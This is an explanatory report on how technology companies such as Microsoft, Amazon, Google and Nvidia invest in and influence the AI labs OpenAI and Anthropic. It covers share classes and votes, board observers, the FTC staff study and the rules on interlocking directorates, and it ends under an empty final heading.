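# Corporate partners in AI labs: governance roles, oversight of joint research, and influence

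## Who the corporate partners of AI labs are

A corporate partner of an AI lab is a technology company that invests in the lab and also supplies it, sells its models or works with it on technology. An AI lab here means a company that develops large general-purpose AI models. Most of what outsiders know about such partnerships concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic by 2023, and Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia followed in late 2025.

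Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, so each competes with the labs it funds. As it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, Anthropic described the three companies in its prospectus as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Such a partner may have some say over what a lab researches, when it releases a model or whom it works with next. It is hard to establish how much, because the companies keep many of their contracts private and redact large parts of those they publish.

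### What each side gets

AI labs need computing more than anything else. They train models by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, and the same sort of chips produce every answer a model gives. The chips sit in data centres that also need power, cooling and fast networks. Cloud providers own such data centres and rent out the computing in them; the three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Muppidi and Huang explain in *Future in motion* that giants like these have the cash and credit history to buy chips and build data centres, while younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others. Access to particular chips is another reason to partner with a cloud provider. According to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not sell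 the AI chips they had designed, so a lab that wanted to train on Google's chips had to rent them.

In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It had revenue of $16.3 billion but still made an operating loss of $693 million.

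AI labs need capital, and a company that wants a lab as a customer has a reason to provide it that an ordinary investor lacks. Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, and Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic then spent much of the money on the two investors' cloud services.

Partners also bring customers. Many businesses already buy computing through an Amazon, Google or Microsoft account and can add Claude to the same bill. The cloud provider collects the payment, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue this way in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

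Microsoft's accounts show most clearly what a partner gets back. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this was more than Microsoft earned that quarter from either Xbox or search and advertising. Microsoft did not disclose how much of the money was payment for cloud services and how much was its agreed share of OpenAI's revenue.

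The investments have paid well, at least on paper. Nolan (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

The technology and early knowledge that partners gain are harder to value. In an internal document that the FTC later quoted, staff at one cloud provider wrote that the company risked being shut out of important work if it waited for its own models to mature, and that it would learn how to refine such models faster through a partnership. A cloud provider also has to order chips and build data centres long before it can rent them out, and a leading lab can tell it what the next models will need.

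### Shares, votes, notes and boards

A shareholder owns part of a company, gains when it grows, and may receive part of its profits. Most ordinary shares also carry a vote on decisions the company puts to its shareholders, above all the election of directors, but a company can issue shares without votes. Anthropic has issued such non-voting shares, which belong mainly to what its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls "strategic business partners".

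A company's directors form its board, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises the managers who run the company day to day. Changing a lab's course by formal means therefore usually requires votes on the board or enough shareholder votes to change its members.

Amazon and Google did much of their investing in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Until the exchange, the lender is a creditor and has no shareholder's vote. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. At the higher price, $1,000 of notes converts into about 198 shares, which were worth about $16,400 when Anthropic (2026) listed on the Nasdaq exchange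 in November at $83 a share.

### Four kinds of tie

Technology companies have attached themselves to AI developers in four main ways, and they often combine them.

In a minority investment, the partner buys less than half of the lab, which stays a separate company with its own board. The best-known case is Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which was about 27% after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 and had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

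A supply contract need not involve ownership. The lab agrees to buy computing, often for many years, and the supplier has the rights of a seller. For example, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI. OpenAI, which came to need more computing than Microsoft could provide, joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a data-centre project that Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* values at $500 billion.

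Some technology companies have licensed a start-up's technology and hired its leading staff instead of forming a partnership. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept that June and Google with Character.AI in August. The start-up continues to exist under the same legal owner, but most of what made it valuable moves to the larger firm.

A company that fully acquires a lab is its owner rather than an outside partner, so it can give the lab instructions. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, now runs Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's Gemini models.

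### The main partnerships of OpenAI and Anthropic

The table below is current as of late 2026. Dollar figures for investments show what partners paid or promised, which is far less than the holdings are now worth.

| Partnership | Start | Money | Votes and board role | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 2019 | More than $13bn invested; stake of about 24% | Board observer, without a vote, until July 2024 | Microsoft receives part of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap; in October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy a further $250bn of cloud services |
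| Amazon–Anthropic | 2023 | About $18bn invested and up to $15bn more promised; stake of about 14.7% | No votes, board seat or observer | Anthropic must buy at least $110bn of cloud services by April 2036; it uses Amazon's chips; Amazon sells Claude |
| Google–Anthropic | By 2023 | About $23bn invested by October 2026, then $10bn in November; stake of about 13.7% | No votes | Anthropic must buy at least $114.5bn of computing by 2033; it uses Google's chips; Google sells Claude |
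| Microsoft–Anthropic | Late 2025 | $5bn promised in 2025; bought shares in November 2026 | No votes on the November shares | Anthropic must buy $44.9bn of computing; Microsoft sells Claude |
| Nvidia–Anthropic | Late 2025 | $10bn promised in 2025; set to buy $10bn of shares in November 2026 | No votes on the November shares | Nvidia designs some of the chips that Anthropic uses |
| Broadcom–Anthropic | Notes agreed March 2026 | Up to $42bn of loans; bought shares in November 2026 | No votes on the November shares | Equipment leases worth $161.2bn |

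The table's entries for Anthropic come mostly from its stock-market filings, as reported by Hindustan Times and other outlets, and a few need caution. The table lists Amazon's investment as $18 billion with an option on $15 billion more, but NDTV Profit and Mint's *Explained* both give $13 billion with an option on $20 billion. Both pairs add up to $33 billion, so Amazon had probably already paid the first $5 billion of the optional money.

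The two percentages come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* and are based on a smaller share sale than the one that took place, so the true stakes are probably a little lower.

The November entries refer to a private share sale that ran alongside the public one. Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, the chipmakers AMD and Micron, and an arm of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of these shares. This may be the same $10 billion Nvidia had promised a year earlier, so adding the two could count the money twice.

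Broadcom is both a supplier and a lender to Anthropic, and its loans pay for what it supplies. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic never receives the money as cash. Instead, the notes cover the quarterly rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom on leased equipment, and the interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt.

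Much less is public about OpenAI, which has no plans to list its shares before 2027 and so has published no prospectus. Outsiders know its terms with Microsoft mainly from what Microsoft tells its shareholders, from announcements and from leaks.

### The FTC staff study

Company filings cover money and risk for investors, but include little about how partners deal with each other in practice. The best single source on that is the FTC staff study of January 2025. The FTC enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to answer written questions and hand over documents, even when it is not pursuing a case against them.

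In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their AI partnerships. It chose the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships because public reports indicated that they were the largest. The commission asked for the agreements and for documents explaining the strategy behind them. It also asked how the partnerships worked in practice, including decisions about new products, governance or oversight rights, and the subjects of regular meetings. Its other questions covered competition, access to scarce inputs such as computing, and what the companies had told other governments.

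Few outsiders ever see material of this kind. The companies had to produce it, and much of it dates from before anyone knew that a regulator would read it. [This gives it a weight that press releases lack.]

The study still has serious limits. Staff combined or anonymised their findings to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership contained a particular term. For example, the study reports that partners held certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees", so readers can't safely attribute a given right to Amazon or Google. The companies' information also ends in September 2024, when Google's reported investment in Anthropic was $2.55 billion. Two years later it was about $33 billion. Since September 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement twice, in October 2025 and April 2026, and Microsoft and Nvidia have formed partnerships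 with Anthropic.

Staff also wrote that the study did not assess whether anyone had broken the law and was not a formal legal or economic analysis. It therefore cannot be cited as a finding against the companies or as a clearance of them. The study is good evidence of the kinds of terms such deals contained in 2024, but weak evidence of who holds which rights today.

### Formal rights and practical leverage

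A partner can influence a lab through formal rights or practical leverage. Formal rights are legally enforceable powers granted by a company's charter or a contract: a vote at a shareholders' meeting, a seat on the board, or a consent right, which lets its holder block a specified decision by withholding agreement. Practical leverage comes from what the lab would lose if the partner became less helpful, whether that is computing, money, customers or skilled people. It doesn't depend on a contract, and the partner often doesn't have to say anything, because the lab's managers can work out which decisions would upset a supplier they cannot quickly replace.

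Amazon has no vote at Anthropic and no director or observer on its board. Yet Anthropic trains and runs models in Amazon's data centres and sells through Amazon's cloud. It told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming". Judging Amazon's influence by votes alone or by supply contracts alone could therefore lead to very different conclusions.

Some contractual rights give partners influence because the lab needs their money. Amazon will release its remaining $15 billion in portions of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

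Labs and their partners also have leverage over each other. A customer that provides 11% of Microsoft's revenue has some hold over Microsoft, and Amazon has built a data-centre campus dedicated to Anthropic's models that would be difficult to fill if Anthropic left. Lawyers can read formal rights in the unredacted parts of documents, but finding leverage requires looking at what labs and partners did when their interests diverged.

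## Large shareholdings without votes

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but neither can vote for its directors. This restriction is in Anthropic's charter, the founding document that defines the rights of each class of share. Microsoft cannot choose OpenAI's directors either, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

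The table draws on accounts of the prospectus in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and in Financial Express. "General votes" are votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including electing the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on Anthropic's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors and the founders | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes |
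| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes the directors in a majority of board seats |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain special matters only |

Class A and Class N shares have the same claim on Anthropic's value, so Amazon gains as much from a rise in the share price as a member of the public with the same number of shares. Classes F, T and E have no claim on the company's value and exist only to distribute power.

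A Class N share becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer under conditions set in the charter. Amazon therefore cannot obtain votes by passing its shares to a subsidiary. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which is not a corporate partner, will also hold Class N shares so that it does not vote, according to a close reading of the prospectus on the blog thezvi. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to such a fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

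The single Class F share always carries 50.1% of general votes, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic justified this by calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

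The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run. This is only a slight exaggeration, because although they do vote, Founder LLC can outvote all of them combined.

Class N holders do generally get a separate vote on charter changes that would worsen their class's rights, under the Delaware law that governs Anthropic. Amazon holds 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%, so together they could block such a change, but neither could do so alone if every other holder supported it. The vote would protect the terms of their investment but give them no say over which models Anthropic builds or releases.

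### The voting arithmetic

Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the listing and that Amazon owned 14.6% of them. The 14.7% figure came from a filing two days before the listing and assumed a smaller public sale.

In the earlier filing, Amazon's shares made up 14.7% of all the capital and 33.9% of Class N, so Class N must have been 43.4% of the capital (14.7 ÷ 33.9). Google's figures give the same result (13.7 ÷ 31.6). Based on the final share count, Class N is slightly smaller, at just under 43%.

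Google's final holding is slightly smaller than the 1.79 billion shares reported in Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. That figure includes 135.1 million shares that Google was to buy for about $10 billion alongside the listing. At the final price of $83, Google got only about 120 million for that amount.

The next table applies these proportions to the final share count. Entries marked "about" are estimates.

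| Holder | Shares | Part of the capital | Part of general votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Class N) | about 1.92bn | 14.6% | 0% |
| Google (Class N) | about 1.78bn | about 13.4% | 0% |
| All other Class N holders | about 1.9bn | about 15% | 0% |
| Buyers in the public offering (Class A) | 0.98bn | 7.4% | about 6.4% |
| All other Class A holders | about 6.6bn | about 50% | about 43.5% |
| Founder LLC (Class F) | 1 share | 0% | 50.1% |

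The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion for the seven of them, which could add at most 11 percentage points to Founder LLC's 50.1%. The actual addition is smaller because the list includes options and other shares the founders do not yet own.

Giving Amazon's shares votes would make little difference today. If each Class N share had one vote and Founder LLC kept its 50.1%, the other shareholders would split the remaining 49.9%. Amazon would get 14.6% of that, or about 7.3% of all votes, and Google would get about 6.7% of all votes. Founder LLC could still outvote all the other shareholders combined. For now, the founders' special share therefore limits the partners' power more than Class N's lack of votes does.

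### Who elects the seven directors

| Seats | Who elects the director | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody outside the trust |
| Three | Holders of general votes | Founder LLC, which has 50.1% |
| One | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, which must consent to an appointment or removal |

Boston 25 News reports that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the seven founders, sits on it. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on nominating committees but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

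By Anthropic's count, the trust elects four of the seven directors, a majority. But one of those four must be someone both the trust and the founders accept, so each side can be sure of only three seats. Amazon and Google have no part in filling any of the seven.

Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share ends, and the employees' Class E shares end with it. Class A holders would then presumably decide the shareholder seats among themselves, and Class N's lack of a vote would begin to matter. Anthropic has prepared for this with a staggered board. The directors will form three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election in any year. An investor who wanted to replace most of the board would have to keep winning elections for at least two years, and would still have no vote on the trust's seats.

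### What changes if Amazon sells

Amazon cannot vote, but selling its shares would create votes for the buyers. If it sold its whole holding to unaffiliated buyers, about 1.92 billion new Class A shares would be added to the existing 7.6 billion. The buyers would own a fifth of Class A and have about 10% of general votes. Founder LLC would still have 50.1%, so the other Class A holders' share of the vote would fall from 49.9% to about 40%.

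Anthropic has a reason to care who buys Amazon's shares, because a single buyer would become a large voting shareholder at once, while thousands of small investors would rarely vote together. After the Class F share ends, a single buyer's block would carry about a fifth of all general votes.

It also has a reason to care when Amazon sells. Amazon's shares were worth about $159 billion at the listing price, and selling them quickly would probably lower the price for other shareholders, including employees.

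Amazon must keep its shares for six months to a year after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Bercea notes that the Class N shares that Google and six other companies bought alongside the listing are under no such agreement, although US securities law restricts their resale.

### Convertible notes

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024, both times through convertible notes, which it has converted into shares in stages. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that some of the notes had become preferred stock, whose holders are usually paid before common stockholders if a company fails. For the listing, Amazon converted preferred stock and more of its notes into Class N shares.

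Amazon still holds many unconverted notes. If it converted them all, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of Anthropic, Asianet Newsable reports. That is 1.56 billion more shares than it owns now. Its percentage would rise less steeply than its number of shares because each conversion also increases Anthropic's total. The 23.8% figure assumes a total of 14.62 billion shares after conversion, based on the share count in the earlier filing. Using the final count, Amazon's stake would be about 23.5%.

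At $83 a share, those extra 1.56 billion shares would be worth about $130 billion. Amazon would give up only about $7.9 billion of debt to get them, even at the higher of its two conversion prices, $5.05. It loses little by waiting to convert, since the notes gain value as the share price rises and Amazon remains a creditor in the meantime. Conversion would not give Amazon any influence over the board, because it would receive Class N shares.

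When Anthropic's value rises, the shares it has promised to holders of its convertible notes become more expensive, and it has to record the increase as a loss. It reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that was a non-cash loss from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

### How a 12% cap fits a stake of 14.6%

Amazon and Google have each agreed to a cap on the percentage of Anthropic's shares they may hold. Infobae reports that the cap is 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. According to Anthropic's filing, Amazon "has elected not to waive" its cap, which implies that it could have. Clubic, citing Bloomberg, reports that Amazon has promised to keep the cap.

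Amazon owns 14.6% of the shares outstanding, so its 12% limit cannot apply to its total holding measured that way. Neither Infobae nor Clubic explains what the 12% is a percentage of, so any answer is an inference.

The 12% cap may be based on a larger share count. Companies often calculate stakes on a "fully diluted" basis, which also counts options, staff awards and other shares promised but not yet issued. Anthropic has about 18.14 billion shares on that basis, and Amazon's 1.92 billion are 10.6% of them. Amazon could then convert about 260 million more shares before reaching the cap, so this count does not explain why it stopped where it did. Amazon's shares would be exactly 12% of a total of 16 billion, which lies between the two published counts.

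Alternatively, the cap may not cover all of Amazon's shares. Clubic describes it as a limit on converting notes, and Amazon held preferred stock before the listing. If the calculation excludes some of that stock, Amazon could own 14.6% of the company and still be within a 12% limit. A larger share count seems a somewhat more likely explanation, since such caps usually cover everything an investor owns, but only the text of the note agreements could show which is right.

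Google's stake, by contrast, is below its 14.99% cap even on the narrow count. Google owned about 12.6% before the listing and about 13.4% after it, and could hold roughly 200 million more shares without exceeding the cap.

Investors often accept caps to stay below the levels at which accounting, securities or competition rules would treat them as more than passive shareholders. Amazon may have accepted its cap for the same reason. A cap that the investor can waive gives Anthropic little protection, and the lack of votes on Class N shares matters far more.

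### The Long-Term Benefit Trust as a barrier to investors

Amazon and Google supplied most of the $7 billion that Anthropic raised in the year to May 2024. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* asked at the time whether the lab's structure could withstand pressure from them. Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Its one Class T share pays nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it.

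An investor therefore cannot buy the trust's power on the stock market. Someone who acquired every Class A share would have 49.9% of the votes for three board seats and no vote on the rest. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who does not share its mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

Those provisions exist because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This could matter if a partner tried to buy the whole lab. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong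 owner, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to turn down such an offer.

The trust cannot give instructions to Anthropic's managers or dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. If it disagreed with how they ran the company, it would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to act. Gadinis doubts that it could always remove a majority of the board, and in fact it can remove only three of the seven directors without the nominating committee's consent.

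Investors can also overrule the trust. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a paper that compared the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper identified a "kill switch" at Anthropic that would let a large enough majority of its investors terminate the arrangement. Big shareholders could use this power to get around the trust if their shares counted towards the majority. Anthropic's earlier charter made this harder by also requiring at least 75% of the directors to approve any charter amendment that changed the trust.

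After the listing, people inside the company seem to hold most of the power to overrule the trust. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. Employees vote on such matters through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. Amazon and Google do not take part in that vote.

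Outsiders had long suspected that the trust might be powerless, partly because Anthropic had published so little about how shareholders could override it. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, returned to the question in 2026 and found mixed evidence. Anthropic announced in April that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. Jay Kreps left the board in May, and by Kingston's count the trust and the shareholders then had three directors each. The trust had only three members at the time: Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and its leader, Neil Buddy Shah, who comes from global health. Kingston thought they might cover foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well.

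The prospectus answers some of these doubts by setting out which seats the trust fills and what the founders can block. Anthropic also intends the trust to have five members. The trust can put three people on the board without anyone's permission, so "powerless" is too strong a word for it. But the critics were right that it cannot take control of the company against the founders' wishes. Their complaint about expertise is also still reasonable, and thezvi describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

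The trust's weakness makes less difference to Amazon and Google than it might seem, because any power the trust lacks belongs to the founders and employees.

### Microsoft's shares in OpenAI

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Microsoft then held about 27% of it, the OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. But the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. This power does not depend on the size of either holding, so the later fall in Microsoft's stake did not change who chooses the directors.

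Without a prospectus from OpenAI, outsiders can only infer which other votes Microsoft has. Under Delaware law, shareholders normally vote on mergers, sales of most of the company's assets, dissolution and most changes to its charter. A charter can limit those votes, as Anthropic's does for Class N.

If Microsoft has the normal rights, its present stake of about 24% would give it substantial but not decisive influence. To block a merger that needed the support of half of all shares, it would need allies holding roughly another 26%, which is about what the Foundation held at the time of the reorganisation.

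OpenAI's arrangement rests partly on an agreement with state attorneys general, who oversee charities. One critic told Fortune that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. If OpenAI persuaded them to let shareholders elect some of its directors, Microsoft, with about a quarter of the shares, would probably gain more than any other investor. The paper that Fortune described rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, though not because Anthropic had resolved the tension between its mission and its investors.

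## Board seats and board observers

A corporate partner that cannot elect a lab's directors can sometimes still send someone to the lab's board meetings. Microsoft had a board observer at OpenAI from November 2023 to July 2024. OpenAI then stopped having observers, and Amazon has none at Anthropic. US competition law is probably part of the reason, since it forbids one person from serving on the boards of two competitors and may also cover observers.

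### What each role allows

Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, a director may attend every board meeting, inspect the company's records, speak and vote.

Directors owe the company a legal duty to inform themselves before they decide and to put its interests ahead of their own and their employer's. A Microsoft executive who became a director of OpenAI would have to put OpenAI's interests first even when the board discussed a contract with Microsoft. Directors with such a conflict usually leave the room and do not vote.

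Observers get their rights from a contract with the company, so the details vary. The contract normally lets them attend meetings, read the board papers and speak, but not vote. It usually also lets the company withhold papers or ask the observer to leave. Boards do this when they take legal advice, because a company that shares such advice with an outsider may lose the right to keep it from opponents in court. Observers promise to keep what they learn confidential but generally owe the company no duty of loyalty, and an observer who works for a partner owes that duty to the partner.

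A member of an advisory committee is normally less involved in the board's decisions. The committee meets separately from the board, sees what the managers choose to show it and gives opinions that the board can ignore.

| | Director | Board observer | Advisory committee member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends board meetings | Yes | Yes, if the contract allows | No, only the committee's meetings |
| Reads board papers | Yes | Usually, with some held back | Only what managers provide |
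| Speaks | Yes | Usually | Yes, in the committee |
| Votes on the board | Yes | No | No |
| Company can exclude them | Mainly over conflicts of interest | Yes, on the grounds in the contract | Yes, it controls what the committee sees |
| Owes the lab a duty of loyalty | Yes | Generally not | Generally not |

Suppose a lab's board has to decide whether to buy computing capacity from a rival of its main cloud provider. A director from the cloud provider would declare the conflict and normally leave before the discussion. An observer from the provider would probably receive the board papers without that item and wait outside during the discussion. An advisory committee member from the provider might have heard months earlier that the lab wanted more suppliers, and might have argued against adding them, but would have no part in the decision.

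### Microsoft's eight months at OpenAI

OpenAI gave Microsoft the observer seat while rebuilding its board, after the previous directors dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. Windows Central's *Microsoft steps back from OpenAI board, will no longer hold observer seat* describes Microsoft as reportedly furious that it had no warning of the dismissal. Many people saw the seat partly as protection against another surprise.

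Microsoft's observer on OpenAI's board was Dee Templeton, whom Gizmodo's *Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI Gets a Boost From Lina Khan’s FTC* calls a top Microsoft executive. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, alleged in court papers that Templeton was a vice president responsible for partnerships and operations in Microsoft's technology and research division. If so, her regular job was closely related to the areas in which the two companies did business and competed.

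Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in a letter of 9 July 2024, "effective immediately". Its deputy general counsel, Keith Dolliver, wrote that the new board had made significant progress and that Microsoft no longer thought its limited role necessary. He also wrote that the seat had given Microsoft insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence".

Others thought scrutiny from competition authorities was the real reason. European Union regulators had announced a month earlier that they would re-examine the partnership, and US and British authorities were already examining it. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at the British firm Fladgate, said it was not hard to conclude that this scrutiny had heavily influenced Microsoft, according to ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat as antitrust scrutiny of artificial intelligence pacts*.

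Microsoft may have given up its observer seat both because it was confident in OpenAI's new directors and because regulators were suspicious, but the second explanation fits the facts better. OpenAI had filled most of its new board by March 2024, four months before Microsoft gave up the seat. OpenAI also ended observer seats for everyone, which Microsoft's confidence in the new directors does not explain. The evidence is still circumstantial. When Musk's lawyers argued in court that regulators' suspicion had prompted the resignation, the judge found that they had offered no concrete evidence.

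Apple agreed in June 2024 to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. Journalists reported in early July that Phil Schiller, who ran Apple's App Store, would attend OpenAI's board meetings as an observer, but Apple never took the seat. Apple was not an investor in OpenAI, so OpenAI seems to have been willing to offer the seat in return for access to customers. The plan would also have put two large competitors, Apple and Microsoft, in the same meetings.

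OpenAI replaced board observers with regular meetings for its main partners and investors, under its finance chief, Sarah Friar. It named Microsoft, Apple and the investment firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures as examples. The meetings were meant to cover OpenAI's progress and strengthen cooperation on safety and security.

Losing the observer seat reduced Microsoft's access, at least formally. A board observer reads the papers prepared for directors and can hear them disagree. At a stakeholder meeting, OpenAI's managers choose what to present, usually after settling the matter among themselves. But Microsoft also had contractual rights to information that did not depend on the seat.

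### Influence without a board seat

Anthropic's partners appear to have even less presence in its boardroom. Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer, according to NDTV Profit. For Google, the clearest evidence comes from documents that Anthropic filed in a Google antitrust case. According to a New York Times report on the documents, quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Google then owned 14% of Anthropic and had no votes, board seats or observer rights. Google has since invested much more but still has no votes.

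The French lab Mistral has taken a middle course with ASML, a Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on chips. ASML (2025) announced in September that it would invest €1.3 billion in Mistral for about 11% of the company, counting shares promised but not yet issued. ASML also got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which its finance chief, Roger Dassen, was to fill. It described this as "an advisory role in Mistral AI's future strategy and technology decisions".

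French law gives companies like Mistral wide freedom to design a "strategic committee", so the title alone does not show how much power a seat carries. Some companies require their committee's approval for large decisions, but ASML's own description of its seat suggests that it can advise Mistral but not block decisions. ASML may still hear about Mistral's plans early enough to influence them. Amazon's much larger holding in Anthropic does not formally give it that access.

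A contract can also let a partner present its views to a lab without joining the board or any other body. The FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships they studied let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the lab. One gave the provider input on certain matters, but the FTC redacted what those were in the published report. At least one also gave the provider advance notice of important decisions.

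These consultation rights are weaker than consent rights because the lab can listen and still do as it planned. Staff wrote that consultation rights might let a partner influence a lab, but that the rights varied in how far partners had used them and how much they could affect daily work. Advance notice is probably the most useful, because a cloud provider that learns of a decision beforehand has time to object, offer better terms or remind the lab how much it depends on the provider's computing.

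Any of the three cloud providers could hold these rights, so Amazon's lack of an observer does not prove that Anthropic can make major decisions without telling Amazon first.

### The rule against shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law of 1914, forbids anyone to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, an overlap known as an interlocking directorate. The rule is meant to prevent that person from helping the companies coordinate prices or plans, or carrying secrets between them. A court does not need proof that any of this happened, according to the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

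In early 2025, the rule applied only to corporations with more than about $48.6 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits. It also exempted overlaps between companies that barely competed. An overlap was lawful if either company's competing sales were below about $4.9 million or below 2% of its total sales, or if competing sales were below 4% of total sales at each company. A director whose position becomes unlawful after election because the companies' circumstances change has a year to resolve it.

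Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. He joined Microsoft's in 2017 and OpenAI's in March 2018, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He left OpenAI's in March 2023. In his complaint, Musk dates the overlap from March 2017. The FTC staff wrote only that one person had served on both boards "for over three years", perhaps counting from Microsoft's first investment in 2019.

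Hoffman said he was leaving to avoid conflicts between OpenAI and the AI start-ups in which his venture capital firm invested. He did not cite the Microsoft seat. He later suggested in interviews that he was unhappy about having to resign.

Hoffman probably did not break the rule. Microsoft had revenue of about $198 billion in the year to June 2022, so the 2% exemption would have protected him unless Microsoft's competing sales reached about $4 billion. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, and Microsoft probably sold far less than $4 billion of products that competed with OpenAI's before then. No court has decided the point, and the answer would depend on which products the court counted as competing. The exemption would probably be harder to use now that Microsoft sells much more AI.

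### Observers and people who have left

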